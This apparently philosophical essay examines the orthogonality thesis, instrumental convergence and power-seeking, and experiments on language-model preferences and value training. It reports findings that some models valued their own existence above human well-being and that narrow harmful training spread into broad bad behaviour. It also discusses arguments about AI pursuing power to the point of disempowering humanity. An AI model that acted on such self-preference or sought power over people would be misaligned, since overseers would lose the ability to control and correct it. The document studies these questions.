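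Bostrom's thesis is not quite true by definition, even though he defines intelligence as skill with means, because it might be impossible to build a skilled pursuer of certain goals. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong defends a narrower version, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals could exist, both as idealised mathematical models and as physical machines. According to a forum post with the same title, anyone who denies the thesis must think that there is some goal no efficient real-world algorithm could have. But if a very capable system could count sand because someone paid it to, it is hard to see why no system could count sand as a final goal.

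### Humean and Kantian expectations

Followers of Hume expect that a system could have any values, however intelligent and rational it is. Followers of Kant think that some values are more rational than others, and that a fully rational being would be moral. If intelligence and rationality increase together, Kant's followers can expect machines to become more moral as they become more intelligent. Such machines might reject the goals their designers gave them, which would make them harder to control, but the goals they adopt instead might be better.

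The Kantian expectation of convergence on the same values depends on a step from skill with means to rationality in Kant's sense, and Korsgaard's work shows that this is a large step. Her argument is about agents who *will* their ends and so commit themselves to the means. A chess program can beat us by picking moves that tend to win, without having committed itself to anything. If it hasn't, her requirements don't apply to it. A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2015) similarly argues that any Kantian convergence would apply only to rational agents with conscious goals, plans and values, and that a machine could be extremely efficient at satisfying its desires without being such an agent.

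Suppose a future system does will its ends. Korsgaard's argument, if sound, would then bear on which ends the system ought to have. But she also insists that agents can violate requirements, as Howard does when he wills to stay alive but drives home from the clinic. We could predict that a skilled agent would adopt moral ends only if we assumed that skill with means makes agents more likely to meet other requirements too. Her argument doesn't support that assumption, and the existence of clever, ruthless people counts against it.

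### Two senses of "intelligence"

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear AI use the word "intelligence" in two senses. They reconstruct the standard argument like this:

1. People could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI threatens the existence of humanity.

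They think the first premise is about general intelligence, which covers almost everything people can do with their minds, including ethical reflection. The second is plausible only if it is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. If "intelligence" changes meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

Müller and Cannon also doubt that any single sense would make both premises true. A chess program that only optimises its moves is harmless because it can't consider anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, it would have to consider things outside the game and realise, for instance, that it can't win if someone turns it off. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They ask why a system that can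 widen its view as the general does wouldn't also consider whether winning at chess matters.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that the system could ask this question and answer it by its own standards. Being able to think about a claim is different from being able to conclude that it is true. A more intelligent system is less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese, because that is false. Similarly, if "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", a Go-playing system would be right to conclude that keeping promises is no better in itself than breaking them. The system could also agree that killing everyone would be worse in the sense of breaking more of the Ten Commandments, and still not care.

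This reply seems to explain why the line isn't arbitrary. The general retreats because retreating will help to win the war, so she has taken a wider view of the means. In another of Müller and Cannon's examples, an adult who lets a child win at chess already cares more about the child than about winning. Neither example shows someone giving up a final goal just by thinking more broadly.

Häggström is less convincing when he suggests that all intelligence is instrumental. When the woman imagined an ordinary February week in a remote village, she found that she no longer wanted to move there, but she learned nothing about means. A biologist asked Häggström why a machine that maximises paperclips couldn't come to see that preserving ecosystems was a worthier goal. He answered that a machine that switched for this reason would never have had paperclip maximisation as its final goal. By this definition,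 an agent can never abandon a final goal because it has found a worthier one, and Häggström admits that his answer is a little circular. The answer assumes that stable final goals are possible, which would be doubtful if there were objective moral truths that any sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and act on.

Müller and Cannon are right that a generally intelligent system could reflect on its goals and revise them, since people do. This is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that such a system might not do so. For example, Villanelle, the assassin in *Killing Eve*, could think carefully about whether to spare Eve and still decide to kill her.

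### Limits on the combinations

Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and a goal must be connected to a system's decisions to count as its goal. A mind that could modify itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A commenter on *General purpose intelligence* pointed out that if a goal is a ranking of all the ways the world might be, there are also more goals than any language could express, because there are uncountably many goals but only countably many expressions. How a system represents its goals can exclude ordinary ones too. AI researchers often use reward functions, which specify a goal by assigning a number to each experience. Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that in any finite environment of the standard kind, there is some way of dividing policies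 into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the present step.

Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and can keep left or right in each. Its designer wants it to keep to the same side in both rooms and doesn't mind which. Let L₁ and R₁ be the rewards for keeping left and right in the first room, and L₂ and R₂ the rewards in the second.

- Left then left must beat left then right: L₁ + L₂ > L₁ + R₂, so L₂ > R₂.
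- Right then right must beat right then left: R₁ + R₂ > R₁ + L₂, so R₂ > L₂.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. A robot whose rewards could depend on what it did in the first room could have this goal, even if it were stupid in other ways. These limits don't favour good goals over bad ones, since a system can represent a patient's death as easily as his recovery.

### What a competent agent must know

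Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that skill does guarantee something about what an agent knows. Their proof covers agents that receive a goal, observe what has happened so far, and choose an action. The goals involve reaching certain states, sometimes in a fixed order. Let *n* be the length of the longest sequence of subgoals the agent can handle, and let *δ* measure how far it falls short of the best possible agent. If *δ* is 0.1, the agent's chance of success is always at least 90 per cent of the best possible agent's.

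Richens and colleagues showed how to use such an agent's choices to estimate the probability *P* that an action will lead from one state to another. The estimate *P̂* satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √[2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − *δ*))]

Suppose *P* is 0.5 and *δ* is 0.1. If the agent can handle sequences of 101 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most about 0.075. With 1,001 subgoals, it is off by at most about 0.024. The method gives the agent goals it can reach in either of two incompatible ways. The agent's choice is evidence of which way is more likely to succeed, and enough choices reveal the probabilities.

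So an agent that is good at reaching many complicated goals must have learned how its environment works. Kant's physician and poisoner need the same knowledge of drugs. But the theorem treats the goal as an input, so the same agent would cure or kill depending on which goal it was given. We can therefore infer a great deal about an agent's knowledge from its competence without learning what it will use that knowledge for. This doesn't prove the orthogonality thesis, because the theorem assumes that the agent will pursue any goal we give it.

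### Reading goals from behaviour

Researchers who use inverse reinforcement learning try to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour and a model of its environment. To do this, they have to assume something about how well the agent pursues its goal. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that behaviour alone can't justify any such assumption.

A machine that always gives patients the deadlier drug may be like the poisoner, or like the physician who wants his patients to recover but always chooses the wrong means. Both explanations fit everything it does, and we can construct a similar pair for any behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann argued that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't settle which one is right, because the perverse explanation can be about as simple as the natural one.

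An agent's behaviour is better evidence of its goals when we already know that the agent is skilled, though we can't infer its goals from skill alone. A machine that has reached a wide range of goals when people assigned them is unlikely to be doing the opposite of what it wants. But agents with very different final goals may still behave alike. Bostrom describes an agent that wants only to calculate the digits of pi. It might cooperate with people only as long as cooperation produced the most digits.

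### What follows about means

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of an agent's behaviour because certain means, such as resources, help with almost any goal. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, objects that this depends on what it is for an action to promote a goal. He argues that accounts of promotion based on probability or expected fit don't support the conclusion that nearly every superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources. The right account of promotion matters for working out an agent's reasons, but less for predicting its behaviour, since an agent that maximises expected utility can choose between its options without one.

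Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers such an agent and assumes that we know nothing about what it wants. He concludes that power is useful for most final goals, but that this may not help us much in predicting what the agent will do. An action that lets the agent choose later between outcomes A, B and C is at least as good, whatever the agent wants, as one that lets it choose only between A and B. But if one action offered A and B and the other offered C and D, we couldn't say which gave the agent more useful power without knowing its goals. Tarsney thinks predictions are more reliable for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which would let them bring about almost any outcome.

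Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help him reach many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people's welfare. He argues that the leading arguments fail to show that a wide range of AI systems would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. His example seems right, but it means that predicting whether a system would seek power this way depends on whether it has goals that would restrain it, and we can't learn that from its skill at reaching goals.

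### Preferences in language models

Experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots, provide some evidence about whether goals change as skill increases. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and asked which they preferred. One outcome was receiving a pet parrot, and another was AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers then gave each outcome an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², chosen to fit the answers by the formula

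P(*x* over *y*) = Φ[(*μₓ* − *μᵧ*) / √(*σₓ*² + *σᵧ*²)]

Here Φ uses the normal distribution to convert the difference between the outcomes into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose the better outcome about 84 per cent of the time.

Larger models had more definite preferences and fewer cycles like the professor's. In the largest, fewer than 1 per cent of randomly chosen triples formed a cycle. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), Mazeika and colleagues also argued that preferences converge across model families.

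Models could converge without skill being the cause, because companies train them on much of the same text and in similar ways, so their convergence may not support the Kantian view. Kant would also not have predicted some of the preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found models that valued their own existence above human well-being. The poisoner's preferences are as coherent as the physician's, so greater coherence would be a sign that a model has stable goals, whether or not they are good.

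Later tests have given mixed results even about coherence. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), utilities fitted to some of a model's choices predicted its other choices with 94.4 per cent accuracy on average across seven models. But the paper reports a gap between these preferences and the models' behaviour. According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, changing a model's deployment context changes how it ranks countries.

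*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) reports a harder test. It used 100 "ladders", each with seven versions of an outcome arranged from worst to best, and had models compare every version with 30 other outcomes, 20 times each. If a model is coherent, improving an outcome should never make the model less likely to choose it. Across 16 model configurations, this held for only 59.5 per cent of the comparisons between a ladder and another outcome. Yet when the models compared two versions from the same ladder, they chose the better one 97.3 per cent of the time.

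The results for three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with and without time to reason before answering, don't show coherence rising steadily with size:

| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| **Nano (smallest)** | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| **Mini** | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| **Standard (largest)** | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because one small dip anywhere on a ladder counts as a failure. This helps explain how a utility function can predict most of a model's choices even though the model often fails it. Still, the results suggest that a system can be very capable without a settled ranking of outcomes. But they come from questions about hypothetical outcomes, and the answers may be weak evidence of what a model aims at when it carries out a task.

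### What training makes likely

Even if a skilled system could have almost any goal, some goals may be much more likely than others. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a forum post, accuses people who worry about AI of inferring what is likely from what is possible, and so exaggerating the chance that AI will be hostile. Bostrom noted that his orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent agent any particular goal. Häggström, developing a suggestion of Armstrong's, describes an intermediate possibility in which intelligent systems revise their goals until they settle on one of a limited number, depending on where they started.

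Heylighen (2026) argues in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that values and intelligence develop together in language models. These models learn from text that people wrote, so they absorb human values along with human knowledge, and these values help them focus on what is relevant. He thinks an intelligence without such values would have far too many possibilities to evaluate. He concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to language models.

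Heylighen is probably right that learning from human text makes some values more likely than others. But a system can use its knowledge of what matters to people without sharing their concerns, as a good confidence trickster does. A system also doesn't have to evaluate every possibility to be dangerous, just as a poisoner can ignore almost everything that might happen and still choose the right drug.

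An experiment by Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, also counts against the stronger conclusion. They trained a small language model, Mistral-7B, to be helpful, then gave copies of it further training based on one of four "constitutions". Three were based on consequentialist, Kantian and virtue ethics, and the fourth on subordination to human beings. Each copy learned from 1,000 examples, half about being helpful and half about responding to harmful requests. For some copies, all the harmful requests came from a single category, such as harassment.

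The copies took on the outlooks the researchers expected. For instance, a copy trained on a narrow set of consequentialist examples agreed with consequentialist statements significantly more than with Kantian ones. People have seriously defended all four outlooks, but Del Pinal and colleagues cite earlier work in which training on narrow, harmful tasks made models behave badly well beyond those tasks. So a model that has absorbed human knowledge from text can still acquire quite different values afterwards.

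We can't tell from the experiment whether this would be equally easy with a far more capable system. The four outlooks differed in how well they carried over to situations unlike the training examples, which suggests that some values are easier to instil than others. Del Pinal and colleagues suspect that an outlook carries over poorly when the model's original training text doesn't represent it well enough. If they are right, that text is a better guide to the model's likely values than the model's skill at finding means.
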